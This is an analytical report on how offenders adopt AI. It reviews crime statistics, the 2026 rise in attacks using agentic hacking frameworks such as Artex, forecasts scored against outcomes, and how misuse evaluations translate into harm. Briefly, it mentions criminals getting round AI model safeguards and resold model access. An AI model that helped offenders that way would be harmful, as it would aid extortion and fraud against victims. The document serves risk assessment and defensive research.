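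The opening sentence of the CBS story gives 84% as a share of surveyed victims, but the headline gives it as a share of attacks. The difference matters because 69% of the organisations had suffered several attacks within a year. If every victim had suffered two independent attacks and 60% of all attacks involved AI, 84% of victims would have suffered at least one that involved AI.

The 84% also covers attackers who used AI "in some way". Semperis reports that 40% of respondents suffered an "AI-based" attack and that 44% said attackers had exploited their own AI systems. These figures add up to 84%, which could be a coincidence. But if Semperis added them, more than half of the headline figure comes from attacks on the victims' AI, which the offenders could have carried out without using AI.

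Victims also have little way of knowing how an attacker worked. Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (2026) covers a survey by another security company, Proofpoint, in which 65% of ransomware victims said AI had made the attack more effective, for example through more convincing phishing emails. But someone who reads a well-written email can't tell whether a chatbot wrote it, or whether a worse email would have worked too. Investigators who examine the evidence sound more cautious. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* (November 2026) describes a ransomware attack that a person and an AI agent carried out together. It was the first case of this kind that Baciu's employer, the security company Bitdefender, had investigated.

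Other headline figures count every attack by an attacker that uses AI, whether or not AI was used in that attack. The disputed 80% from MIT Sloan was the share of about 2,800 ransomware incidents that its researchers attributed to groups using AI. Palmer (2026), in *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike*, reports an 89% rise in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" in 2025. If a gang that carries out 100 attacks a year starts using a chatbot to polish its emails, this method adds 100 attacks to the total, even if the gang attacks nobody new. CrowdStrike itself found that attackers mostly used AI to improve their existing methods.

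Interpol's figure may have the same problem. *AI Accounts for Over Half of Cybercrime in Africa, Says Interpol* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that "AI-driven" crime made up 55% of reported cybercrime on the continent, based on data from 36 countries, but doesn't define the term. The article lists Qilin and Akira, two of the best-known ransomware gangs, as examples of AI-driven ransomware. Total cybercrime losses in the region rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million in 2025, but these totals don't show how much of the increase AI caused.

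### What victims told the FBI

Qilin and Akira were also the two ransomware gangs that victims most often reported to the FBI in 2025. But only 16 of the 3,611 ransomware complaints the FBI received that year mentioned AI. That is 0.4%, about 1/190 of the Semperis headline figure.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center. In 2025 the center began recording whether a complaint referred to AI. Of 1,008,597 complaints, 22,364 (2.2%) did, and they accounted for $893 million (4.3%) of the $20.9 billion in losses.

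| Type of crime | All complaints | Complaints that mention AI | Share of complaints | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Romance and similar fraud | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Extortion | 89,129 | 1,764 | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Fraudulent business emails | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | 16 | 0.4% | 0% |
| Crimes against children | 7,239 | 214 | 3.0% | 0.1% |

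These shares are rough. The FBI's breakdown by crime type leaves out about 40% of complaints that mention AI, compared with 24% of all complaints. The last row also overlaps with the others, because the FBI can add that label to a complaint of any type.

Classifying complaints by whether they mention AI is a clear rule, but it can include frauds that didn't use AI and miss frauds that did. Some fraudsters invite people to invest in an imaginary AI that trades cryptocurrency, so their victims' complaints will mention AI even if the fraudsters never used any. Other victims never learn that a chatbot wrote the messages they received, and the FBI thinks this is common in investment fraud. People aged 60 or over filed 20% of all complaints but only 14% of those that mention AI. Fraudsters may use AI on older people less often, or older people may be less likely to suspect it.

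The average loss was about $40,000 in complaints that mention AI and about $20,700 in all complaints. Most of this gap exists because investment fraud, which causes large losses with or without AI, accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses, so the gap is weak evidence of uplift. Within investment fraud, the average was $145,000 for complaints that mention AI and $118,500 for all complaints. This smaller gap may exist only because people who lose more money write longer complaints, which are more likely to mention AI.

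Total reported losses rose by about $4.3 billion between 2024 and 2025. If the reported AI-related losses are accurate, they could account for at most a fifth of that increase, even if none of them would have happened without AI.

### Did crime jump when ChatGPT appeared?

Because the FBI began to record mentions of AI only in 2025, its figures can't show whether crime rose when AI became widely available. Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, tried to find out from two databases of public reports. AbuseIPDB collects the internet addresses of computers that people suspect of malicious activity, and Chainabuse collects reports of cryptocurrency scams. The paper fits the following model to the weekly number of reports in each:

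reports = starting level + *a* × weeks since the start + *b* (after ChatGPT's release) + *c* × weeks since the release

Here *a* is the existing trend, *b* is the sudden jump at the end of November 2022, and *c* is the change in the trend afterwards. For AbuseIPDB, *b* was 1.12 million addresses a week, a rise of about 24% from the level the earlier trend had reached. For Chainabuse, it was 722 reports a week, a rise of about 76%. Both jumps are far too large to be random noise, and they remained significant under a second statistical model, which for Chainabuse also allowed for changes in the price of bitcoin.

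The suddenness of the increase is a reason to doubt that AI caused it. Adoption normally starts slowly. Even AOHell, a free phishing program, took months to reach repeated use, and WormGPT did not go on sale until seven months after ChatGPT's release. Offenders could hardly have read about ChatGPT, learned to use it and increased worldwide malicious activity by a quarter within a few weeks.

The AbuseIPDB jump also seems to have faded. Luu and Samuel call the later decline trivial because *c* was only −16,670 a week, compared with a jump of 1.12 million. But the decline accumulates, and after 48 weeks it would have removed about 800,000 of the extra weekly reports, leaving roughly 320,000. The estimate of *c* is imprecise, though, and the decline could be due to chance. The Chainabuse trend became steeper after the release.

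Several other things could have caused the jumps:

- FTX, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, less than three weeks before ChatGPT's release. Its collapse gave fraudsters a large group of worried customers to target, and probably made other people more alert to scams.
- The AbuseIPDB data run from January 2022 to October 2023, so they contain only one December, and it comes just after the release. The model can't separate ChatGPT from an ordinary seasonal rise.
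- Both databases count reports. If more companies set their security systems to report suspicious addresses automatically, the total rises without any extra crime.

Luu and Samuel acknowledge that a control series would help rule out such explanations, but the study doesn't include one. A researcher could compare phishing with a type of attack that chatbots help with less, such as flooding a website with traffic. They could also run the same model with dozens of false release dates. If many of those dates also produced large jumps, the jump in November 2022 would be weak evidence that the chatbot's release had an effect.

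### The rise in autumn 2026

The evidence from autumn 2026 is better because it concerns identifiable tools. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a blog post published that November by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes attacks that use "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model carry out a series of attack steps by itself. Their developers intended them for security testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission.

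*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but the agency gave no count. The attackers' AI frameworks work quickly, search exhaustively and cost little to run. They exploit only familiar weaknesses, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The agency said the frameworks offered a typical attacker no new capability, but it also called them "an uplift in capability". Both statements can be true if the uplift is in speed and scale.

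The framework that attracted most attention was Artex. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) gives enough dates to follow its spread:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Developers release Artex as free, open-source software |
| August | Earliest malicious use that the FBI has dated |
| 8 October | Artex disappears from the code-sharing site GitHub |
| 13 November | The FBI issues its first alert about Artex |
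| 24 November | A count of Artex control panels visible online since June reaches 8,427 |

About 90% of those control panels first appeared after GitHub stopped hosting Artex, which suggests that the removal came too late to stop the software spreading. Some of the 8,427 panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so the total isn't a count of offenders.

According to Martin, the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using Artex. Repeated use therefore took at most about four months from the tool's release, faster than in any earlier case. But that figure counts from the release of a particular product, as the Zeus figure does. Counting from the arrival of capable coding agents in January 2026 gives about ten months, and only phishing reached repeated use faster than that.

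On 5 December the FBI issued a broader warning that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted governments, law enforcement and other critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). The FBI named no victims and announced no arrests. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said only that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The FBI's notice calls the campaigns "SI-enabled", for "super intelligence", because of an executive order on terminology. Searches of US government documents for "AI" will therefore now miss some relevant documents.

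In *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, Constantin (2026) reports that the FBI published 102 internet addresses and other signs that defenders can use to recognise Artex. ThreatRoundup adds that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

Some of the apparent rise may come from better detection. The frameworks are noisy, and investigators now know what to look for, as police eventually did with phone cloning. Figures from Japan avoid this problem because they count breaches whether or not anyone has linked them to AI. Nippon.com reported in November that the country's privacy regulator had received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate had risen roughly eightfold. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but a single break-in at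 a shared supplier can also produce reports from many companies.

The timing fits across the three countries. As late as 22 September, Martin wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reports that Britain's rate of nationally significant incidents had barely changed between October 2025 and the following spring, and that hostile states were behind most of them. A new figure for that rate would help show whether the autumn rise consists mainly of minor break-ins.

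### What AI companies caught

AI companies can see what an offender asked a model to do, which victims can't. Anthropic analysed people who had misused its models and found that the most dangerous ones stood out by the attack techniques they requested, not by whether they reached the model through a coding agent or some other way. As advanced requests become more common, the company expects scaffolding to matter more, meaning the code and tools that let a model link several stages of an attack without help. In November 2025 Anthropic disrupted an espionage campaign that already worked this way.

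Artex is ready-made scaffolding that attackers can download, whereas before they had to build their own. AOHell brought the same change to phishing. The availability of ready-made scaffolding probably explains the timing of the autumn rise better than any improvement in the models.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya concludes from Anthropic's data that lack of skill now stops fewer would-be attackers. In support, it cites figures from the telecommunications company Verizon showing that attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier. But Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 organisations hit by ransomware, found that such flaws were no longer the most common cause of attacks. Verizon's figure covers all kinds of breach, so both findings could be right, but together they make it harder to attribute a general trend to AI.

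Individual cases are better evidence on the extortion forecast. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one offender had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Another was selling ransomware that they had developed with Claude and apparently could not have written unaided. The first offender might count as one of the three gangs that the forecast requires, if AI wrote most of the malicious software involved. The second would count only if somebody used the ransomware to extort victims. The 40% of Semperis respondents who reported "AI-based" attacks would represent 480 organisations, but their answers don't show whether AI wrote the software.

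OpenAI and Google reported less dramatic misuse in 2025. Scam operations used ChatGPT to translate and write messages, and state-backed hackers used Google's Gemini to research targets and fix code. In most of these cases, AI helped with one or two steps of an existing routine.

Each company can observe only its own accounts. Martin reports that the autumn attackers often relied on cheap open models or on people who illegally resell access to commercial ones. A company can't monitor a model that runs on the attacker's own computer, so its reports could show little change while attacks increase. The number of accounts it closes also depends on how hard it searches for misuse.

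### Stages of uptake by crime type

By December 2026 offenders had reached different stages for different crimes.

| Crime | Stage | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fake nude images of real people | Routine | Sellers charging as little as $1 in 2023; mass abuse of Grok in early 2026 |
| AI-made videos of child sexual abuse | Repeated use | Thousands of videos found in 2025 |
| Fraud using AI text, voices or video | Sale; probably routine in some large scam operations | Voice bots on sale; scam operations that AI companies caught |
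| Break-ins using AI agents | Repeated use | NCSC and FBI warnings |
| Ransomware attacks run partly by agents | At least first recorded use | Bitdefender's investigation |

Offenders adopted AI fastest for making sexual images. Stable Diffusion, a free image generator that people could run on their own computers, came out in August 2022, and offenders were selling fake nude images by the end of 2023. The lag from release to sale was therefore at most 16 months, compared with a median of 11 years in the earlier cases. Videos came later because video generators took longer to become good enough. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, counted 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. These are counts of files, so a few prolific offenders could account for much of the growth.

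The crime script helps to explain why offenders adopted AI so quickly to make abusive images. They don't need a victim to reply or a bank to release money, and they can try again if an attempt fails. Fraudsters still have to collect their money. Their stage of adoption is the hardest to judge because AI-written text leaves few traces. The 6% of investment fraud complaints that mention AI could seriously understate its use, or could include many complaints about fake trading robots.

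Break-ins had seemed likely to come later because a hacker may get only one chance at a chosen target. The autumn attackers could avoid this problem by trying many organisations and entering those with weak security. An unreliable agent is almost as useful for that approach as an unreliable chatbot is for spam.

Extortionists could be using more AI yet earning less per victim, even as they cause more damage. In the Semperis surveys, the share of ransomware victims who paid fell from 78% in 2024 to 69% in 2025 and 59% in 2026. Sophos also found that the median demand and median payment had fallen, although the average cost of recovery had risen.

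This evidence does not yet justify abandoning the old adoption lags. That would require several AI-enabled crimes committed for money to become routine within a year or two. Many people make fake nude images for reasons other than money, and nobody has firmly dated the routine use of AI in fraud. For AI agents that break into computers, the two-year period ends in January 2028.

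## Scoring the forecasts against the record

People have forecast technology-enabled crime since at least the late 1990s, mostly by convening experts, imagining scenarios or assessing intelligence. The deadlines for enough of these forecasts have passed, or nearly passed, that we can compare their results with what we would have predicted from how long offenders took to adopt earlier technologies.

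### How to score a forecast

A judge needs a date, an observable outcome and a probability. With all three, the Brier score that compared two starting dates for the extortion forecast can also grade a whole set of forecasts:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that offenders will adopt each of two tools, and they adopt only the first.

| Tool | Probability | Outcome | Score |
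|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Second | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |

The two forecasts' scores average 0.41. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% both times would have scored 0.25, which is better because lower scores are better. Scores are comparable only between forecasters who answered the same questions, because some questions are much easier than others.

Most published crime forecasts give no probabilities, but some use words that a judge can convert into them. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the scale that British intelligence assessors follow. "Unlikely" means roughly 25% to 35%, "highly likely" 80% to 90%, and "almost certain" 95% or more, so a judge can use the midpoint of each range. The judge should list claims too vague to convert as unscorable and report how many there were. Counting them as correct would reward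 vagueness, and readers wouldn't know how common it was if the judge dropped them without saying so.

Warnings raise another problem, because people may act on them. Grundy, Rogerson and Pease, in *Criminology and the crystal ball*, argue that the best crime prediction is one that turns out wrong because somebody heeded it. But any failed forecast could then pass for a successful warning. Forecasters can partly solve this by writing down a condition in advance, such as "if manufacturers add no protection by 2028". If manufacturers do add protection, the forecast is void.

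### Panels, scenarios and rankings

The British government set up its Foresight Crime Prevention Panel in April 1999 to look up to 20 years ahead, according to Hansard (2002), the record of Parliament. The panel's *Turning the Corner, 2000* (2000) forecast that technology would let individuals commit much more far-reaching crimes, that crime would globalise faster than police could respond, that more goods and services would require proof of identity, and that electronic crime would grow as people stored more data. According to LinuxSecurity's summary of the programme's thinking, thieves in 2020 would want a person's whole digital identity instead of their car stereo.

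These forecasts were right about direction. But the panel gave no quantities and no dates within the 20 years, so the forecasts would also have looked successful if online crime had grown a tenth as much as it did.

The panel also suggested that property crime might fall while violent crime rose. The Crime Survey for England and Wales, which includes crimes that victims never reported, showed large falls in both theft and violence between 2000 and the pandemic, so the panel was right about traditional theft and wrong about violence. If online fraud counts as property crime, the property crime forecast is doubtful too. Police figures for 2020 appear to fit the panel's forecast better, with Crest Advisory reporting that thefts fell 26% in a year and violence against the person rose 2%. But lockdowns explain much of that fall in theft, and one year's change can't test a 20-year forecast.

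Other papers from the programme made even less definite forecasts. *Re* (2000), a mailing-list post from that September, describes one with two scenarios for 2020, a "socially exclusive" world and a "socially inclusive" one. Together these allow for almost any outcome, though they may still help planners. Department of Justice Canada's *Predicting Crime*, a review of this literature, says the programme also suggested that expensive home technology might attract more burglars, which is hard to reconcile with falling property crime. The review describes two statistical models that used the same assumptions about consumer spending and unemployment. One predicted rising property crime in Britain, and the other a slight fall in burglary. Both forecasts were specific enough to check, and burglary fell, as the second model predicted.

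In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues considered AI technologies that already existed or were plausible within five years, or by about February 2023. They expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper and more common, introduce new ones, and make attacks more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace.

Their examples had mixed results. Fraudsters began impersonating people with synthetic speech. In 2019 an insurer reported that a British energy company had sent about €220,000 to a fraudster after a call in a cloned voice. But no known attacker has used a swarm of thousands of tiny drones. The general prediction that attacks would become cheaper and more common was right, but this happened later than predicted, since ChatGPT was less than three months old when the five years ended. A generous reading could allow more time, because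 the five years applied to the technology and not to the crimes. The prediction about fine targeting looks weaker. Some romance fraudsters used AI to hold more personal conversations, but spammers and the attackers of autumn 2026 mostly used it to reach more targets.

In February 2019 the Dawes Centre for Future Crime at University College London brought together 31 people from universities, business and government to rate AI-enabled crimes up to 15 years ahead. The organisers counted 18 crimes in their ranking, although they described 20. Small groups rated each crime for harm, profit, achievability and difficulty of stopping it. The organisers then combined the average ratings:

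severity = the smaller of (achievability + difficulty of stopping) and (harm + profit)

A crime needed to be both feasible and damaging to rank highly. Fake audio and video of real people ranked first. The other five in the top group were driverless vehicles used as weapons, tailored phishing, disruption of AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail and AI-written fake news.

A judge can score a ranking by pairing each crime that offenders have committed repeatedly with each one that they apparently haven't, and checking which ranked higher. The Brier score doesn't apply because a ranking has no probabilities. Six of the 20 ranked crimes had fairly clearly reached repeated use by December 2026: impersonation, tailored phishing, fake news, fraudulent "AI" products, AI-driven hacking and fake reviews. Four apparently had not: driverless vehicles as weapons, criminal use of military robots,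 AI attacks on financial markets and small burgling robots. The ranking earns one point for each pair in which it put the repeated crime higher, and half a point when both crimes were in the same group (high, medium or low). It gets 15 points from the 24 pairs, or 63%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

This result is fragile, because leaving out driverless vehicles alone raises it to 75%. The delegates had rated vehicle attacks as highly achievable, although fully driverless vehicles were not yet available and an attacker would have had to override their safety systems. The test is also slightly unfair, because the ranking measured severity as well as likelihood and the 15 years run until 2034. The more serious failure is that the organisers had no separate category for fake sexual images, the first AI-enabled crime to become routine.

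### Intelligence assessments

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has published the forecasts that are easiest to score. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* came out in January 2024 and covered two years. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* followed in May 2025. Five of the agency's claims are clear enough to score, at least provisionally.

| Claim | Published | Probability | Outcome by December 2026 | Score |
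|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers make more advanced uses of AI before 2025 | January 2024 | Unlikely (30%) | No clear public case before 2025 | 0.09 |
| Criminal use of AI increases by 2027 | May 2025 | Highly likely (85%) | Yes | 0.02 |
| Attacks grow through existing methods, not new ones | May 2025 | Highly likely (85%) | Yes, so far | 0.02 |
| Most groups use or adapt available AI models | May 2025 | Almost certain (97.5%) | Yes, on the available evidence | 0.00 |
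| Fully automated advanced attacks by 2027 | May 2025 | Unlikely (30%) | Not yet | 0.09 |

The average Brier score is about 0.045, far better than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. But these were easy questions. A forecaster who gave a 95% chance that each existing pattern would continue would have scored 0.0025. That rule is risky in general, since it would score 0.90 on any question where the pattern broke, but it shows that a good Brier score need not reflect much insight.

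The NCSC's main claim in January 2024 was that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks. Nobody can score this claim, because nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without AI. The NCSC proposed treating increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks as a sign that attackers had harnessed AI, but attacks can increase for many other reasons. In an announcement later that year, the NCSC described criminals as using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks. This is poor evidence that the forecast came true, because the agency was repeating its own claim in almost the same words.

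The most useful claim, which gave defenders something specific to watch for, is only partly resolved. In May 2025 the NCSC judged it highly likely that skilled criminals would try to get round the safeguards on AI models and commercial security-testing tools, then sell the results as a service. Sixteen months later, attackers were misusing Artex and similar testing frameworks. A strict judge would still leave the forecast open, because Artex was free rather than commercial and there is little evidence yet about sales.

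The agency's warnings have since become harder to score. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes its head, Richard Horne, warning of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents. That phrase isn't on the official scale and could mean 20% or 60%.

### How the old cases did

In 2022, nobody published a forecast of AI-enabled crime based on these old cases. The comparison below uses rules that a forecaster could have written then, but anyone choosing them now knows what happened, which is an advantage the other forecasters didn't have.

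| Question | What the old cases suggested | What happened by December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which crimes come first? | Those where failure is cheap and nobody has to collect money | Fake sexual images, spam and fraud before break-ins by AI agents | Right |
| Which offenders gain first? | Skilled ones, then novices once someone packages the tool | Mainly experienced programmers until mid-2026; ready-made attack frameworks since | Mostly right |
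| Mainstream or purpose-built tools? | Both: ordinary email, but special phishing kits | Mainstream models far more than criminal chatbots | No clear prediction |
| How soon? | Median waits of nearly 5 years for repeated use, 11 for sale and 12 for routine use | Sale within 7 to 16 months; routine image abuse within about 3½ years | Too slow |
| How large? | Steady growth in losses, with no explosion | No sign of an explosion in 2025; autumn 2026 still unclear | Right so far, on weak evidence |

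The timing result is less damning than it looks. Among the six earlier technologies with a dated sale, only Zeus went on sale in less than five years. If AI were another member of that group, it would have a two-in-seven chance of doing the same. For repeated break-ins by AI agents, the lag is about ten months counting from the arrival of capable coding agents, or about four years from the release of ChatGPT. Both fall within the old range of 8 to 96 months, but that range is wide enough to include almost any plausible lag.

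Historical reasoning has also produced wrong forecasts. In the winter of 1998/99 Grundy and colleagues used the idea of the crime harvest to predict new harvests from the euro, the Year 2000 computer bug and digital television. They expected sabotage to pass unnoticed among the bug's breakdowns, but there were few breakdowns to hide it. They thought distinctive aerials would mark homes worth burgling, but digital television became universal in Britain while burglary fell. They predicted a harvest from the euro "unless very carefully managed", a condition that makes the forecast hard to prove wrong. Their general pattern of innovation, harvest and repair fits phone cloning well, but it wasn't enough to predict which products would follow it.

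### Predicting each old technology from the others

A back-test applies a forecasting method to past cases with known outcomes. The simplest version removes one technology, predicts its lag from the median of the others, and repeats this for each technology. For example, the technologies other than phishing have a median lag of 70 months before repeated use. Phishing took eight months, so the error is 62 months.

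The table compares this method with two crude guesses.

| Stage | Cases | Average error using the other cases | Average error, always guessing 1 year | Average error, always guessing 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated use | 5 | 3.5 years | 3.6 years | 2.5 years |
| Sale | 6 | 4.8 years | 8.2 years | 5.5 years |
| Routine use | 5 | 5.0 years | 10.4 years | 6.4 years |

For sale and routine use, forecasts based on earlier technologies are much more accurate than always predicting "within a year". For repeated use, they hardly improve on that prediction, and always predicting five years is more accurate, although it is easier to pick a good number after seeing the outcomes.

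This version also uses later cases to predict earlier ones, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. A stricter test uses only lags that were complete when each technology appeared. For repeated use, it predicts phishing from phone cloning alone, both uses of Bitcoin from cloning and phishing, and printed guns from those two plus Silk Road. The average error rises to 44.5 months, which is worse than the error of about 36 months from the alarmist's constant guess of one year on the same four cases.

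Range forecasts are no better tested. For repeated use, three of the five lags fall between the shortest and longest of the other four. Any five different lags would give the same result, because only the shortest and the longest fall outside the range of the others. The back-test also omits technologies that offenders ignored. With so few cases, it gives some support to using the old lags to estimate when a criminal technology will become a product or a routine, but almost none to using them to estimate when it will have its first few victims.

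### Why wide use can bring small gains

All these lags measure uptake. None measures uplift, and the two can differ greatly. If a tool speeds up one part of an offender's work, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *s*) + *s* ÷ *k*)

where *s* is the share of working time that part takes and *k* is how many times faster the tool makes it. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Suppose a fraudster spends 20% of the day writing messages and AI makes the writing ten times faster. The fraudster can now handle 1 ÷ (0.8 + 0.02) = 1.22 times as many victims, a gain of 22%. Even instant writing would give only 25%. If a subscription costs $20 a month, every fraudster might sensibly buy one, so uptake would reach 100% while uplift stayed small. Uplift would be zero if the supply of bank accounts already limited the number of frauds.

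Agents could be different. By the same formula, if an agent made 90% of the work ten times faster, the offender could do about 5.3 times as much. A survey that found every fraudster using AI could not distinguish between these two cases.

Unusually, the NCSC's January 2024 assessment forecast uplift directly, by type of attacker and stage of attack. It expected novices to gain significantly in phishing, moderately in tools such as malware, and not at all in moving through a network after breaking in. But it didn't quantify these ratings, and some of the gains start "from low base". An attacker who goes from one successful attack a year to two has doubled their output, but may still matter less than an expert who improves by 10%.

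The forecast is also inconsistent. Its table shows a greater uplift in tools for novices than for organised gangs, but its text says it is highly likely that any uplift in areas such as writing malware will be limited to people who are already capable. The case of the offender who sold ransomware they apparently could not have written without Claude supports the table rather than the text.

Analysts can still use old cases to study uplift by looking at the crime script, the sequence of steps in an offence. The cases suggest that gains will be small where AI speeds up a step that was already easy, and larger where it removes a bottleneck. This helps analysts decide which steps to examine, but not estimate how large the gains will be.

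### Does the autumn of 2026 refute the cautious view?

The cautious view of early 2026 comes from *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, which found no major disruption of hacking. The marked rise in AI-assisted attacks began in September, after the study's data end, so it doesn't contradict that finding. But readers might have inferred from the study that change would stay slow, and the rise casts doubt on that forecast.

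S-curves always start slowly, so a late upturn is normal and its absence so far doesn't by itself refute that forecast. But an S-curve can fit a flat period, a steep rise or a new plateau, so the forecast can't be tested until someone states how fast offenders can plausibly copy each other.

The Japanese figures suggest that copying was probably not the whole explanation. Suppose AI was involved in 5% of breaches in the spring and caused all of the roughly eightfold rise by October. AI-assisted breaches would then have grown about 140-fold in five months, doubling every three weeks. Offenders would have to persuade one another extraordinarily quickly to produce that. A smaller number of existing attackers could do it more easily by each using an agent to attack many more targets. (One breach at a shared supplier could also inflate the count.)

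On 3 November, Martin reported that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws. Three weeks later, the British agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both statements can be true if the attackers were using old flaws, as the agency said they were. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* followed in December. A step change in what AI can do may still spread gradually among offenders, so the two explanations are not strict alternatives.

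Better data could show which explains more of the rise.

| Data | If more offenders are adopting AI along an S-curve | If existing attackers suddenly became more productive |
|---|---|---|
| Number of separate attackers | Rises steadily, starting before September | Changes little |
| Attacks per attacker | Changes little | Jumps |
| Weekly attacks since January 2026, under one definition | Small but accelerating growth before September | Flat, then a jump soon after a tool or model appears |

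Neither pattern would settle whether the cautious view was right about who benefits. To judge that, investigators would need to know how many of the attackers were novices and whether AI agents had begun collecting and laundering the money. Martin notes that Artex was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission, but one serious victim is weak evidence on either point.

Data on ransom payments would help answer both questions. Tracing companies could use the public ledgers to see how many previously unseen groups began receiving money after September, how much each received and how they moved it.

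## Using the forecast to design and read misuse evaluations

Estimating the harm from an AI ability requires both adoption lags, which help predict when offenders will use it, and misuse evaluations, which help estimate how much they will gain from it.

### What the tests measure

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) lists the usual kinds of test for AI cyberattack capabilities. In some, a model answers questions about hacking. In others, it tries to break into a program and find a hidden piece of text, or to attack a simulated company network. Uplift studies compare how well people with the AI and people without it do the same task.

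An uplift study comes closest to measuring uplift as defined here, but even a perfect one measures only how much the AI changes people's chance of completing the task. It doesn't measure who would attempt the crime, how often they would try, or whether the tested step was the one holding them back. The non-profit SaferAI similarly complained in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) that no cybersecurity benchmark at the time linked particular scores to concrete threats, such as whether a model could run a ransomware attack by itself.

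### From a test score to harm

The missing quantities fit into one formula:

expected added harm = attempts × change in success probability × harm per success + added attempts × new success probability × harm per success

The first half of the formula covers crimes that offenders would have attempted anyway. The second covers attempts that happen only because of the AI, whether by newcomers or by existing offenders who now try more often. The formula assumes that each success does as much harm as before. If AI also lets offenders rob richer victims, the estimate must also include the extra loss per success.

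Suppose offenders make 10,000 attempts a year to steal from business bank accounts, and each success costs the victim £20,000. They first have to build a fake website, which they manage 88% of the time because they rent a phishing kit. They then have to trick someone into entering a password (5%) and get the money out (20%). Multiplying the three gives a success rate of 0.88%, or 88 thefts a year. The table compares two imaginary AI models, each of which helps with one step.

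| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Step tested | Building the website | Getting the money out |
| Test result without AI, then with it | 20%, then 90% | 20%, then 25% |
| Gain in the test | 70 points | 5 points |
| Offenders' success at that step before AI | 88% | 20% |
| Success rate of the whole crime with AI | 0.90% | 1.10% |
| Added harm from existing attempts | £40,000 | £440,000 |
| Added attempts | None | 2,000 |
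| Added harm from those attempts | None | £440,000 |
| Total added harm per year | £40,000 | £880,000 |

Model A's test gain is 14 times as large as model B's, but model B does 22 times as much harm. The people in model A's test had no phishing kit, so the measured gain includes work that a kit already does. The website step also succeeds 88% of the time, so perfecting it would raise the success rate of the whole crime by only 14%. A perfect way to get the money out would raise that rate fivefold.

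The multiplication assumes no hard bottleneck. If the offenders controlled only enough bank accounts for 88 thefts a year, model A would add no harm.

The table also assumes that every offender uses the AI from the first day. The adoption forecast can replace that assumption. If a growth curve suggests that a quarter of offenders will use model B in its first year, the added harm from existing attempts in that year falls from £440,000 to £110,000.

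Two biology studies look rather like model A. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to AI models were about four times as accurate as novices without them on computer-based tasks relevant to biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested novices in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked through tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from genetic material. A random half could use the leading AI models with the safety filters switched off, and the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core workflow, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

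Those percentages mean that about four people succeeded in one group and five in the other. A trial of this size would miss a true doubling of the success rate more than half the time, so although it is good evidence against a fourfold gain, it is poor evidence that there was no gain.

### Finding the costly steps

The DeepMind framework is meant to test the skills that matter to attackers. Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and on Google's files on past break-ins, and selected seven common types of attack, such as phishing and malware. They divided each attack into phases, looked for the phases that take the most resources, and picked tests of the skills those phases require. They aim to estimate how much a model would reduce the resources needed for an attack.

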